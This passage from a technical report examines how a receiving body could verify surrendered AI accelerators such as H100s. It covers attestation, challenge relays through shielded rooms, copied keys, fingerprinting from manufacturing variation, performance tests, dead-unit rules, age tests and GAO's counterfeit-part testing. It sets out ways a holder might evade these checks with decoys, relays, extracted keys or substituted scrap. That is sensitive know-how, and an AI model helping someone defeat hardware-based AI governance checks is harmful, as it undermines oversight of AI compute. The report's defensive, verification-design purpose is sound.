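AMD offers a different service, described in its *Why Device Provenance Matters*. A customer scans a barcode or enters a serial number and receives a manufacturing record signed by AMD, including the die's lot, wafer and position. The signature proves that the record came from AMD, but the device itself doesn't sign anything, so a copied serial number would bring up the genuine chip's record. The service still shows that a chipmaker can answer inquiries about individual dies. It initially covers "AMD silicon components", and AMD does not say whether these include its Instinct data center accelerators.

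Cross-industry standards may eventually make the checks more uniform. AMD helped develop one that lets a protected program on a server securely retrieve the identity of an attached device. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-center equipment, has published a specification in which devices use identity keys to attest to their configuration. Neither shows which existing accelerators contain such keys, so a receiving body would have to ask every maker whose chips it expected to accept.

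### Relaying the challenge to a genuine chip

Including a new random number in each challenge stops a holder from replaying an old answer, but a decoy could forward the challenge to the declared H100 elsewhere and return that chip's reply. The signature, certificates and random number would all be correct. Attestation proves only that the genuine chip answered, so the inspector also has to make sure that it answered from the test bench.

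The easiest relay needs no special hardware in the accelerator. In Intel's description, the GPU's server can be local or remote, and the driver on that server provides the evidence. If inspectors sent challenges to a computer that the holder controlled, software on that computer could pass them to an H100 in another building. The receiving body can prevent this by using its own computer and driver, as it would for reading serial numbers.

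The holder could still hide a transmitter inside the decoy, or send signals out through its wiring. Measuring the delay would not reliably expose this. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the normal response time varied by one millisecond, that could hide a round trip to a chip up to 150 kilometers away.

A shielded room would address the problem. Its metal walls block radio signals, and staff can control every cable that enters. Power needs to come from batteries or through a filter, because signals can also travel along power lines. Staff would close the door before generating the challenge, so that nobody outside could learn it in time. They could check the shielding beforehand by running a transmitter inside and looking for its signal outside.

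Checking for revocation and fetching the reference values require an internet connection, which would defeat the purpose of the room. But Intel's software collects and submits the evidence in separate steps, so the computer in the room could save the signed report and certificates for staff to verify outside. Intel warns that its own challenges may expire if the service is slow, so the receiving body should issue the challenges itself and set a longer limit.

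This procedure is inferred from how a relay works, and there appears to be no published trial of it on accelerators. It also does not prevent cheating inside the room, where one genuine H100 in an eight-GPU server might answer for seven dummies. All eight would then report the same device identifier, unless the dummies had their own keys, so inspectors need to compare the identifiers as well as count the successful replies.

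### Copied keys

A shielded room does not help if the decoy contains a copy of the genuine chip's key, because the decoy can then respond without any outside communication. Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an attacker with physical access to an accelerator and advanced laboratory equipment could extract its keys.

NVIDIA does not claim to prevent this. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the system protects against basic physical attacks, such as using a device to read data passing between the processor and the GPU, but not against sophisticated ones. Gu and colleagues say attacks that involve opening the package are difficult and likely to damage the silicon permanently.

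The risk that extracting a key will destroy the chip matters more to a holder, who wants to keep using the chip, than to a spy, who wants its data and may not care whether it survives. Each chip also has its own key, so keeping 1,000 H100s would take 1,000 successful extractions. These obstacles should stop most companies, but a state could practice on scrap chips and might eventually develop a method that leaves the chip working. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, consider robust protection against tampering essential for hardware-based verification, potentially including protection against state-level attackers.

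Someone could also have copied the keys without extracting them from a chip. If factory equipment generated the keys and loaded them into the fuses, someone at the factory might have saved them. NVIDIA could reduce this concern by explaining how it creates the keys and letting independent experts examine the process.

Revoking certificates offers limited protection. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes a service that gives the current status of a device's identity certificate, but NVIDIA would have no reason to revoke a certificate if the holder kept a key extraction secret. NVIDIA could, however, revoke the certificate of every chip that the receiving body recorded as destroyed. A holder that had secretly kept one of those chips could not then use it for customers who required attestation, but could still train AI models on it.

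A copied key also does not give a decoy the computing power of an H100, so a performance test could expose it, as could opening the package. The receiving body should run these tests even if the signature is correct.

### Genuine chips that fail

An honest holder's accelerators may also fail attestation. NVIDIA has documented one cause, a memory repair on Hopper GPUs with HBM3, a generation of high-bandwidth memory. When a memory channel is faulty, NVIDIA's diagnostic process can permanently disable the channel by programming fuses, so the GPU does not have to be sent back for replacement. NVIDIA says the repaired GPU still operates normally.

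But the repair changes the measurements in the attestation report, and older drivers do not recognize the change as legitimate. The verifier then finds a mismatch and rejects a genuine GPU. NVIDIA lists five affected driver versions, from 550.54.14 to 550.113, and recommends r550.127.05 or later. The title of its advisory gives a range that ends at 550.90.12, so a technician who read only the title could wrongly conclude that 550.113 is unaffected.

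When a test shows a mismatch, inspectors can repeat it with a current driver to distinguish a memory repair from altered firmware, because a repaired GPU should then pass. Rejecting every mismatch without this check would mean accusing honest holders of fraud, and excusing every mismatch as a memory repair would give dishonest holders an excuse for altered firmware.

Some failures come from the test setup. Intel's software for the C programming language reports an error if any GPU in the computer is an unsupported model. NVIDIA requires all the GPUs in a server to be in confidential mode at the same time. If NVIDIA's verification service is unavailable, Intel's returns no result. A receiving body needs rules for these cases before the first delivery, or staff will have to invent them under pressure. The following responses are inferred from how attestation works.

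| Result | Possible causes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No signed reply | Dead GPU, unsupported model, faulty setup or a decoy | Try a second computer already tested with a genuine GPU, then treat the unit as unidentified |
| Signature or certificate chain is invalid | Decoy, altered GPU or corrupted data | Repeat once, then hold the unit for laboratory inspection |
| Signature is valid but the measurements differ | Repaired memory with an old driver, or unexpected firmware | Update the driver and firmware, then repeat |
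| Certificate is revoked | Known security problem, or a chip already recorded as destroyed | Ask NVIDIA for the reason and keep the unit |
| Device identifier has appeared before | Same chip presented twice, or a copied key | Find and compare both units, if the first still exists |
| Device identifier differs from the one declared | Substitution, unreported repair or clerical error | Ask for the repair record and check the register |

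### Fingerprints from manufacturing variation

A fingerprint comes from the way a chip behaves, so it does not depend on a stored secret that someone could extract. Factories cannot make two dies exactly alike. Transistors and wires vary slightly in size, which makes signals arrive a little earlier on one die than on another. A physically unclonable function, or PUF, turns these differences into a repeatable response. In principle, nobody, including the factory, can make a second chip with the same variations. However, a forger may not need one if a computer can imitate the responses.

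Tee and Happel's fingerprinting program runs on an unmodified GPU. It builds on a technique by Hohentanner and colleagues that makes different parts of the chip race each other. NVIDIA GPUs contain blocks called streaming multiprocessors, and an H200 has more than a hundred of them. In each round, one thread (a single sequence of instructions) on each multiprocessor waits briefly, then reads a shared counter and adds one to it. The numbers the threads read show the order in which they arrived, which depends partly on tiny differences in the silicon.

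The program repeats the race many times and joins the results into one list of numbers, the fingerprint. A number called the seed determines the delays and selects the threads, so a different seed should produce a different fingerprint. This lets an inspector use the seed as a challenge. If each chip had only one fingerprint, a holder could record it and replay it like a serial number.

To compare two fingerprints, the researchers subtract the numbers position by position, ignore any minus signs and add up the differences. Suppose the register has the fingerprint 3, 1, 4, 2 for chip A and 1, 4, 2, 3 for chip B, and an inspector measures 3, 2, 4, 1. The distance to A is 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 and the distance to B is 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8, so the measured chip is probably A. Real fingerprints are much longer. Repeated measurements of one GPU also usually vary a little, and occasionally a lot.

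Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 H200s rented through the cloud provider vast.ai. They ran it 10 times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the registered fingerprints and used the other two to test whether they could identify the GPU. They averaged the results over the possible ways of dividing the runs. A single test run matched the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they took two runs and kept the better match, they identified the right GPU every time. In a separate test of eight GPUs with 16 seeds, the fingerprints from different seeds were clearly distinct.

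These are good results for a small experiment, but the 95% confidence interval for the paired runs extends down to 98.5%. The true error rate could therefore be as high as 1.5%, or 150 errors in a surrender of 10,000 accelerators. That figure comes from choosing among 24 GPUs, which is easier than choosing among thousands.

The researchers have not tested whether a fingerprint stays the same after a GPU is transported, switched off and on again, or run at a different temperature. All three would happen in a surrender, because a GPU measured in the holder's data center would be moved to another building and run in a different server, perhaps years later. If its fingerprint had changed, the inspector might mistake an honest delivery for a substitution. Tee and Happel suggest recording fingerprints under a range of conditions, or modeling the changes and correcting for them.

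The method's resistance to forgery is also untested. It is secure only if nobody can predict or simulate a GPU's response without having the GPU. Tee and Happel designed it to check a chip's location from a distance, where a forger would also have to answer within a strict time limit. The time limit matters less in a shielded room, because a decoy there cannot contact the genuine chip. The check still needs both the shielded room and the receiving body's own host computer, because fingerprint results travel through the same computer and cables as a signature, and a decoy could otherwise relay either one from the genuine chip.

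The holder must not see the registered seeds in advance, because it could run them on the genuine chip and store the answers in the decoy. Inspectors should therefore measure the chips on their own equipment and save some seeds for later. Tee and Happel also propose developing several fingerprinting programs, so that a holder preparing a decoy would not know which one to expect.

### One claimed identity or a million records

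An inspector can check whether an accelerator is the one named on its label by comparing its fingerprint with a single record. The inspector can also ignore the label and identify the accelerator by searching the whole register, but this requires a much more distinctive fingerprint.

Suppose the fingerprints of two different chips match once in a million comparisons. A random H100 delivered under another chip's serial number would then have a one-in-a-million chance of passing. If all 10,000 H100s in a delivery were such substitutes, the expected number to pass would be 0.01.

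Now suppose the inspector compares one unidentified H100 with a million records. The expected number of false matches is the number of records multiplied by the false-match rate:

1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1

If an inspector compares a chip's fingerprint with 1,000,000 records, and each comparison independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%. The inspector might find both the correct record and a wrong one, or only a wrong one if the chip was never registered. Searching for 10,000 chips would produce about 10,000 false matches.

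The study of 24 GPUs cannot show whether the real rate is close to one in a million, because 24 GPUs form only 276 pairs. It also identified each GPU by its closest match, and there is always a closest match, even for a chip that is not in the register. In a surrender, inspectors would need to set a maximum distance for a match. Lowering that limit would reject more substitutes but also more genuine chips.

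Measuring each chip with several seeds would reduce the errors. If two seeds each had a false-match rate of one in a million and their errors were independent, the combined rate would be one in a trillion. The errors may not be independent, though, since two similar chips could produce similar results with many seeds. Only a test on a large number of GPUs could show whether the errors are independent.

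### Accelerators that nobody measured

Fingerprints cannot identify most existing accelerators, because no public register of their fingerprints exists. Tee and Happel envision measuring chips before sale, but an H100 sold in 2023 has no earlier fingerprint to compare with a measurement at delivery unless someone happened to take one. The device key is more useful for these chips, because an H100 has had a certificate since manufacture, which NVIDIA or the holder could link to a serial number even if nobody had measured the chip before.

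A new fingerprint can still reveal that a chip has been presented twice under different labels, because it would match one the receiving body had already recorded. This fingerprinting method needs only software, so it might also work on A100s, which cannot attest, but Tee and Happel tested it only on H200s.

This is also a search, and it has the same problem with false matches. A delivery of 10,000 units contains about 50 million possible pairs. At a false-match rate of one in a million, inspectors would get about 50 false alarms from an entirely honest delivery. They could clear most of them by measuring both units again with a new seed, ideally side by side. To do this, they would have to keep each unit until they had tested the whole delivery.

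The receiving body could also measure each unit's fingerprint at the initial test and again before destruction, to check that it is the same unit. This requires only one comparison per unit, and both measurements could use the same type of computer at a similar temperature. The fingerprint would only need to last a few weeks.

Inspectors could extend the period by visiting data centers to fingerprint chips when holders declare them. A match at delivery would show that the holder had surrendered the chip the inspectors measured. Because a match would not establish the chip's model, inspectors would also have to confirm during the data center visit that it was an H100.

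## Running the chip to test its model and condition

The receiving body has to run a unit at full load and measure the results to find out whether it can perform like an H100, because neither a signature nor a fingerprint shows this. Data centers already run similar tests when they receive a new cluster.

### An acceptance test on the receiving body's own server

*ClusterBench* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger et al., 2026) describes how a university computing center in Erlangen, Germany, tests its machines every two weeks. The center runs a separate program for each component, so a poor result points to the faulty part. Each program runs for at least 10 minutes to put the component under sustained stress. A receiving body could adapt three of the center's tests and add measurements of memory capacity and power. It would run them on its own server, in the shielded room that stops a decoy from getting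 outside help.

The first test is matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in training an AI model. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes about 2n³ operations, because each of the n² numbers in the answer needs n multiplications and about n additions. With n = 16,384, this is 8.8 trillion operations. Staff should time the multiplication with the server's clock, since altered firmware could slow the accelerator's own clock and make the unit seem faster.

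They also have to check the answers, because a decoy could return random numbers very quickly. A method devised by the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds makes this cheap. In this small example, the server sends A and B, and the accelerator returns their product, C:

```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |        | 43  50 |
```

The server then picks a random column of numbers, say (1, 1). It multiplies B by the column to get (11, 15), and A by that result to get (41, 93). Multiplying C by the original column also gives (41, 93), so the answer passes. If the accelerator had returned 51 instead of 50, the last step would have given (41, 94). For the large matrices, the check takes less than a five-thousandth as much work as the multiplication, so an ordinary processor can do it. Staff have to allow for small rounding differences.

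They should repeat the test at several precisions (number formats of different lengths), because GPU models differ in how much circuitry they have for each. For example, the H100 has circuits for 8-bit floating-point numbers, and the A100 does not.

To test memory capacity, the server fills the accelerator's memory with random data and reads all of it back. The data is random because a decoy could return zeros without storing anything. To test bandwidth, a program repeatedly reads three long arrays from memory, combines them and writes the result to a fourth.

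The links between accelerators need a group test, in which every unit sends data to every other unit at once. If the other units are reference samples, a slow result points to the unit under test, though the unit itself may not be defective. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) lists connectors and improper installation among the causes of link errors, so staff should reinstall a failing unit and repeat the test.

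Ujeniya and colleagues took their power figures from nvidia-smi, which relies on the accelerator's own readings. A receiving body should instead put its own meter on the supply. High consumption proves little, because an electric heater can also draw 700 watts. But if a unit returns correct answers at an H100's speed while drawing 50 watts, other hardware must be doing the computation.

Testing every unit is practical. If installing and testing eight accelerators in a server took an hour, 20 servers could test a delivery of 10,000 H100s in about 63 hours.

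### An H100 beside an A100

The table compares published peak figures for the A100 and H100. The matrix multiplication speeds, link speeds and H100 memory bandwidth come from *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The A100's memory bandwidth and both power limits come from Ujeniya and colleagues. *DumpsterCluster* lists the A100's memory bandwidth as 1,555 GB/s, but that appears to be the figure for the 40-gigabyte version.

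| Measurement | H100, 80 GB | A100, 80 GB | What an H100-level result rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit matrix multiplication, trillion operations per second | 989 | 312 | An older or much slower die |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 80 GB | Missing or dead memory stacks |
| Memory bandwidth | 3,350 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s | Older memory or a missing stack |
| Links to other accelerators | 900 GB/s | 600 GB/s | An A100, an H800 or a broken link |
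| Power limit | 700 W | 400 W | Little on its own |

At these speeds, the H100 would multiply the large matrices in 8.9 milliseconds and the A100 in 28. Neither chip reaches its peak speed in practice, but an H100 running at 70% of its peak would still be more than twice as fast as an A100 running at its full peak. The two chips can't be told apart by memory capacity.

One test is not enough to identify cut-down models, because they differ from the H100 in different ways. The H800 should fall short only in its links to other chips. Tom's Hardware's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs* describes the H20 as "massively cut-down", but it has increased memory bandwidth, so an inspector who measured only memory bandwidth might accept one as an H100.

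A holder that altered the software or firmware could falsify any figure the unit reports about itself, including its name, memory size, clock speed, temperature and power draw, but could not make an A100 return correct answers three times faster as measured by the server's clock.

Different GPU designs also round the results of long calculations slightly differently, and *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes using these differences to identify a chip's model. A decoy could imitate an H100's rounding in software, but the extra work would slow it down. Rounding does not distinguish two GPUs of the same model.

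The register has to name the exact version of each chip. The H100s in Erlangen have 94 gigabytes of memory and a listed bandwidth of 2,410 GB/s. An honest holder of that version would fail a test designed for the 80-gigabyte one.

### Where to set the pass mark

Chips of the same model run at different speeds. Ujeniya and colleagues found that matrix multiplication speed varied by less than 5% across 304 A100s over several months. An earlier survey of several large clusters, *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022), found more variation, 8% on average and 22% at most, with a few GPUs taking up to 1.5 times as long as the median one. Heat causes part of the variation. The air-cooled A100s in Erlangen slowed down as they got hotter, while the water-cooled H100s showed no such pattern. But *PAL* (2024) reports that cooling does not explain all of the variation and that slow GPUs stay slow, which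 it attributes partly to differences in manufacturing.

These differences are too small for an A100 to be mistaken for an H100. Suppose the median H100 on the test server performs 692 trillion operations per second, 70% of its peak. An H100 that took 1.5 times as long to do the same work would perform 461 trillion, still almost 50% above the A100's theoretical maximum. The receiving body could therefore set a low threshold for confirming the model, say 400 trillion, and a higher one for checking condition, say 90% of the median. A unit that scored between the two would probably be a genuine H100 with a fault or poor cooling. Staff could clean it, run it beside a reference sample and record the result.

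Testers can set a much stricter threshold for memory bandwidth, which varied by less than 0.05% on the A100s. Ujeniya and colleagues found similar stability on H100s and H200s. An 80-gigabyte H100 with one of its five memory stacks dead would lose a fifth of its bandwidth and capacity, far more than normal variation would explain.

The marks also have to allow for parts that are switched off in a healthy chip. The H100's die has 144 streaming multiprocessors, but NVIDIA sells the module with 132 active so that it can use dies with small defects. The A100 has 108 active. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a program that times memory access from each multiprocessor in turn, which could show how many respond. Memory also changes in use. Cui and colleagues explain that the GPU replaces a faulty row of memory with a spare one, and that an A100 or H100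 can also stop using a bad address. A unit missing a few addresses for this reason may otherwise be healthy.

Performance is poor evidence of which individual H100 a unit is. Ujeniya and colleagues found that repeated results from one component stayed within 1%. If the speeds of 10,000 H100s spread over 5%, a test that precise could only sort them into about five groups, averaging 2,000 chips each. Tee and Happel did tell 24 H200s apart, but they needed a program designed to bring out tiny timing differences.

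### When to call a unit dead

An accelerator that fails the test may only need a restart. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures in AI training, separates faults that leave the hardware usable from fatal ones, which require a reset, repair or replacement. In 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In a study of 256 GPUs, restarting the training processes resolved 73%.

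Even a fault that *Leto* would class as fatal may disappear after a reset. Cui and colleagues recorded an incident in which a control processor inside a GPU failed and made the GPU inoperable until staff rebooted the whole server. Other faults are intermittent, and *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) describes a server that lost contact with a GPU three times in ten months. Before recording a unit as dead, staff should reset it, restart the server, try a second server and repeat the test a few days later.

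The opposite error is to pass a unit that computes quickly but sometimes wrongly. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) traced 37 interruptions of a training run at Meta to seven servers that produced bad numbers, and some of the investigations took days. The remedy was to run exactly the same training repeatedly and look for servers whose results differed. A receiving body could do the same with matrix multiplication.

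### How often accelerators fail

The share of H100s that die in ordinary use matters because a holder can hide scrap among the dead chips. Published figures do not establish this share, since most count interruptions to work rather than dead chips.

In Meta's run on about 32,000 GPUs, HBM faults caused 155 interruptions and faulty GPU computing caused 50. *RangeGuard* (2026) cites an earlier Meta run, on 16,384 H100s, in which uncorrectable memory errors stopped the work 72 times in 54 days. If each error had permanently disabled a different GPU, Meta would have lost 0.44% of the GPUs in that run, a rate of about 3% a year. Memory errors probably disabled fewer than that, because many GPUs recover from them, but other faults would add to the total.

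Cao and colleagues counted replacements directly in a cluster they built from 128 second-hand V100s (NVIDIA's model before the A100) and ran for a year. Of 58 incidents, 50 needed only a reset. The other eight were hardware failures, seven in processors or network cards and one in a GPU. That is a GPU failure rate of 0.8%, well below the paper's 6.25% for all devices together. The researchers had stress-tested the GPUs beforehand and removed unsuitable ones, so untested GPUs would probably fail more often.

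IBM fared worse. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), it reported a monthly hardware failure rate of 2–5% in its AI infrastructure, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. The figure does not separate accelerator failures from others.

The sources also disagree about which part fails most often. Cui and colleagues studied 1,168 GPUs on an American supercomputer over 855 days and found that errors elsewhere in the GPU were over 30 times as common as memory errors. At Meta, memory was the leading cause of interruptions. The difference may come from the hardware, since the supercomputer's H100s were new and little used. *Leto* cites a production study in which uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent on H100s as on A100s, possibly because the H100s had more memory. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that links caused the largest share of failures, 29.4%, on a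 newer cluster of 504 GPUs.

A receiving body could use these figures to defend an allowance for failed chips of either 1% or 5%. If the allowance for 10,000 H100s were 5% and the holder's real failure rate were 1%, the holder could hand over 400 scrapped units without exceeding the allowance and keep 400 working ones, worth about $12.4 million.

Warranty records would narrow the range. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, says that NVIDIA's warranty usually lasts three years and that NVIDIA normally replaces a defective GPU. A company with valid warranties should therefore have few dead H100s in storage, and NVIDIA could confirm which ones it had replaced. Smuggled chips have no warranty, so their owners have more reason to keep dead units or have them repaired.

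### The repair trade in Shenzhen

NVIDIA cannot legally repair its restricted chips in China, and around a dozen small companies have taken up the work. In a report carried by BNN Bloomberg, Reuters describes two of them, both in Shenzhen. A co-owner of the first said it had repaired NVIDIA's gaming GPUs for 15 years before it began working on AI chips in late 2024. The firm says it now repairs up to 500 NVIDIA AI chips a month, mostly H100s and A100s, and its advertising shows a test room with space for 256 servers. The second firm, which used to rent out GPUs, says it can repair up to 200 a month. Both firms asked not to be named, and nobody appears to have checked their repair figures.

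The first firm charges the equivalent of $1,400 to $2,800 per GPU, and the second charges about 10% of the GPU's original price. The work includes diagnosing and repairing memory faults and replacing broken parts. Industry sources told Reuters that an NVIDIA GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair.

In Tom's Hardware's assessment, repairers can probably replace components that regulate power, straighten damaged pins and resolder a package, but they can't save a unit with a cracked die or an interposer that has come apart. Such failures are relatively rare, but the failed units would make ideal decoys for a holder because they are genuine, labeled H100s that no repairer wants.

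The repair trade therefore affects a surrender, because a dead H100 may need only a $2,800 repair to work again. The scrap left on the market should also consist increasingly of units beyond repair, because repairers will pay for the ones they can fix.

### Rules for dead units

If the receiving body rejects dead units and demands working ones, the holder keeps hardware that it may be able to repair. Suppose 200 of a company's 10,000 H100s are dead, and repairers can revive half of them for $2,800 each. The company would spend $280,000 to regain 100 accelerators worth about $3.1 million. If the body instead accepted dead units as equal to working ones, the holder could again buy scrap and surrender it in place of working chips. The table compares these two rules with three others, with effects inferred from the holder's incentives.

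| Rule | Effect on an honest holder | What a dishonest holder can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Reject dead units | Must find working replacements | Repair the rejected units and use them |
| Accept dead units as equal to working ones | None | Deliver scrap and keep working chips |
| Take dead units but record them separately, without full credit | Must explain or pay for each failure | Pay, if the retained chip is worth more |
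| Give credit only if the die and all the memory are present | Gets no credit for units stripped for spares | Deliver complete scrap |
| Give credit only if inspectors saw the unit dead at declaration, or the holder reported a later failure at once | More inspections and paperwork | Enter scrap in the register at the start, or fake a failure later |

The third rule is the best starting point because it separates accepting a dead chip from giving credit for it. The receiving body would take every dead chip, so that nobody could repair it, and then decide what the holder still owed. A holder with few failures and good maintenance records might owe nothing. A holder with unusually many failures could have to deliver working chips or pay a charge well above their market price.

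Requiring the die and memory to be present would stop holders from stripping valuable parts before delivery, although inspectors would have to X-ray or open the package to check. Holders could still deliver dead chips with all their parts. To prevent that, inspectors need to have tested the chips when the holder declared them. If a unit worked in March and arrives dead in June, either it failed within three months, which should happen to few units, or it is a different unit.

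Staff also have to identify chips that do not start, and could use repairers' methods to do so. If the fault is in the power circuits, repairing the board or moving the package to a working one might revive the chip for long enough to sign a challenge. If the holder had substituted scrap, the signature could reveal that it was the wrong chip.

### Electrical tests of age

Estimating a chip's past use could help test the holder's account. A chip that supposedly ran for three years should show wear, whereas a factory reject kept as a decoy might show almost none.

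A chip's speed is a poor guide to its age. Transistors slow down with use, but Vakil, Niknia and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs*, explain that designers allow for this by running a chip below its initial maximum speed, typically by 5–10%. The chip can then keep its rated speed for five to seven years, so tests of age have to look for subtler changes.

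Williams, Lind and colleagues (2020), in *Silicon Dating*, looked for signs of use in SRAM, the memory built into a processor. Each SRAM cell has two opposed halves, and whichever half switches on first when the power comes on determines whether the cell starts as 0 or 1. Holding the same value for a long time wears one half more than the other, so a cell that has mostly stored 0 becomes more likely to start as 1. Ordinary programs store more 0s than 1s, so a used chip tends to start with more 1s than a new one.

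The researchers tested the idea on a small Texas Instruments microcontroller with 512 bytes of SRAM. They switched each chip on 51 times at 20°C and recorded the starting value of every cell. They then simulated years of use by running five typical programs on the chips at high voltage and temperature. Without knowing which program a chip had run, the method correctly classified 72.9% of chips with five months of simulated use and 84.1% of those with five years. Knowing the program raised the figures to 82.8% and 92.0%. Most of the change came in the first three or four months, so the method is better at separating used chips from new ones than at telling two years of use from four.

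In *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis*, Saadat Safa, Mosavirik and Tajik (2023) sent a weak signal into the wires that supply power to a chip and measured how much came back at each frequency. Wear changes the chip's electrical resistance, which changes the reflection. They measured 12 genuine microcontrollers of one type and 10 of another to establish the normal range, then aged one chip of each type for 216 hours at 5.5 volts instead of 3.3. Both aged chips fell outside the normal range at some frequencies, as did a chip they had deliberately damaged. With only one aged chip of each type, the experiment cannot give an error rate.

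Vakil and colleagues' own method compares circuit paths that age quickly with paths that age slowly. It doesn't require a genuine chip for reference, but it requires the chip's design files, so using it on an H100 would require NVIDIA's cooperation.

No one appears to have published a trial of any such test on an AI accelerator. The SRAM method would face two obstacles on an H100. Staff would have to read the memory before the start-up code overwrote it, which would probably also require NVIDIA's help. An accelerator's SRAM also holds constantly changing data, so its cells may wear more evenly than those of a microcontroller that runs one program for years. The reflection method would need reference samples on the same type of board, and a repaired board might look like an aged chip. The receiving body could try both methods on a few H100s with known histories, but until someone does, maintenance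 logs and earlier test results are better evidence of a chip's past.

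## Laboratory inspection of packages and dies

A dead accelerator cannot sign a challenge or multiply matrices, so inspectors have to judge what it is from its materials and structure. They can use the same methods on a working unit that gives odd results. Laboratories developed these methods for small components, some costing only a few dollars, and most of the evidence about how well the methods work comes from those components.

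### What each method sees and misses

Visual inspection comes first because it is cheap enough to do on every unit. A technician looks through a microscope for scratches, uneven lettering, straightened or recoated contacts, and top and bottom surfaces that differ in color. The technician sees only the outside, so a fake with a clean finish can pass.

GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) describes how one laboratory uses solvents to reveal false surfaces. Technicians try to wipe off the lettering with a mixture of mineral spirits and isopropyl alcohol, then apply acetone to dissolve any added coating. If the coating resists acetone, they use Dynasolve, which breaks down epoxy and may expose the original markings. Solvents don't affect markings engraved in bare silicon, and on some genuine parts they remove the real lettering.

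X-ray fluorescence (XRF) identifies chemical elements. The instrument directs X-rays at a small area, and each element there emits X-rays at characteristic energies. XRF can show that solder or plating has the wrong composition, but it provides no information about the circuit.

X-ray imaging shows the inside of a closed package, including the outline of the die, the wires and the solder joints. It does not show whether the circuits work, and an ordinary X-ray image is not detailed enough to show what the circuits do.

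A scanning electron microscope produces a highly magnified image with a beam of electrons. Inspectors use it to find marks left by sanding, sandblasting or lapping (grinding a surface flat) to remove the original lettering. The laboratory that GAO hired usually examines only two pieces from each batch this way.

A technician can open the package with acid or a cutting tool and examine the die under a microscope. The die often carries its maker's name, a part number and a revision number, and the technician can compare its layout with that of a genuine die. This inspection provides the most direct evidence of what a chip is, but opening the package normally ruins the chip.

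### GAO's purchases

GAO tried all these methods on parts it had bought undercover for the Senate inquiry, between August 2011 and February 2012. It invented a company with an owner, employees, a website and an entry in the government's register of contractors. The company applied to three internet platforms where dealers sell hard-to-find military components. Two admitted it, one without receiving all the documents it had requested. None of the three contacted the company's references.

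The company asked for new parts in their original packaging and received replies from 396 dealers, 334 of them in China. For each order, GAO chose the first of the lowest-priced dealers that gave enough information for a purchase. It bought 16 parts, all from dealers in China:

- Seven were obsolete or rare parts, ordered under their real part numbers.
- Five had real part numbers, but GAO asked for date codes later than the last date of manufacture.
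- Four had invalid part numbers, which GAO ordered by changing the portion of a real number that specifies performance.

GAO sent the first 12 to SMT Corporation, the distributor and test laboratory whose vice president testified to the Senate. SMT judged all 12 to be suspect counterfeits. GAO did not have the other four tested, because the manufacturers had never made parts with those numbers. Forty dealers had offered to supply those four parts. One dealer also offered to supply a part that GAO had requested using an entirely made-up number.

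Nine of the 16 orders were for parts with late dates or invalid numbers, which did not exist, so no dealer could have filled them honestly. The seven obsolete or rare parts therefore better indicate what an ordinary buyer would have received. For each test, the table shows how many parts failed out of those SMT could test.

| Test | Obsolete or rare parts that failed | Parts with impossible dates that failed |
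|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | 7 of 7 | 5 of 5 |
| Opening the package and examining the die | 6 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Scanning electron microscopy | 5 of 7 | 5 of 5 |
| X-ray fluorescence | 4 of 7 | 2 of 5 |
| Real-time X-ray imaging | 2 of 7 | 1 of 5 |
| Standard solvents and scraping | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Dynasolve | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Package shape and dimensions | 1 of 7 | 0 of 5 |
| Solderability | 0 of 7 | 1 of 5 |

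Visual inspection found problems with every part, which is encouraging because it is the simplest test. But these dealers were selling cheap parts and had put little effort into them. Some had heavy scuff marks, and others had no markings at all. A holder trying to keep a $31,000 accelerator could afford to make a more convincing fake.

X-ray imaging missed nine of the 12. SMT detected the other three on X-ray because pieces from the same purchase contained different dies. If a holder delivered a thousand identical decoys, their dies would all match, so inspectors would need to compare them with an X-ray image of a genuine unit.

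Examining the die exposed one clear fraud. SMT opened two samples of a memory chip used in at least 41 US weapon systems and found dies from a competing manufacturer, with a different part number. One die had a 1986 copyright date and the other a 1992 date. In six of the nine failures, however, SMT objected because dies from the same batch had different markings or revision numbers. Such differences are suspicious in parts sold as a single production batch, but they would mean little in a surrender, where an honest company might deliver 10,000 H100s bought over several years.

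Results from one method also helped interpret results from another. When SMT opened samples of a multiplexer, a chip that routes several signals to one place, the dies had too few markings to identify them. But Dynasolve had already uncovered another manufacturer's name and part number on the outside, so the dies could not be the right ones. One of the memory chips with an impossible date contained dies consistent with the genuine part. The forger had only changed the date, from 2003 or earlier to 2007.

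GAO warns that its sample was not representative and cannot show how common counterfeits are. The sample also cannot show how often the tests flag genuine parts as counterfeit, because GAO describes no genuine parts among those it sent to SMT. The visual inspectors scored 12 out of 12, but they would have got the same score by failing every part regardless of its condition.

### How a standard matches tests to risk

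The GAO purchases came before there was a common standard for this kind of testing. SAE International, an engineering standards body, issued one, the *AS6171 Test Methods Standard*, in October 2016. The standard applies when a buyer decides to use parts that lack a record tracing them to the original manufacturer. Surrendered chips would often lack such a record.

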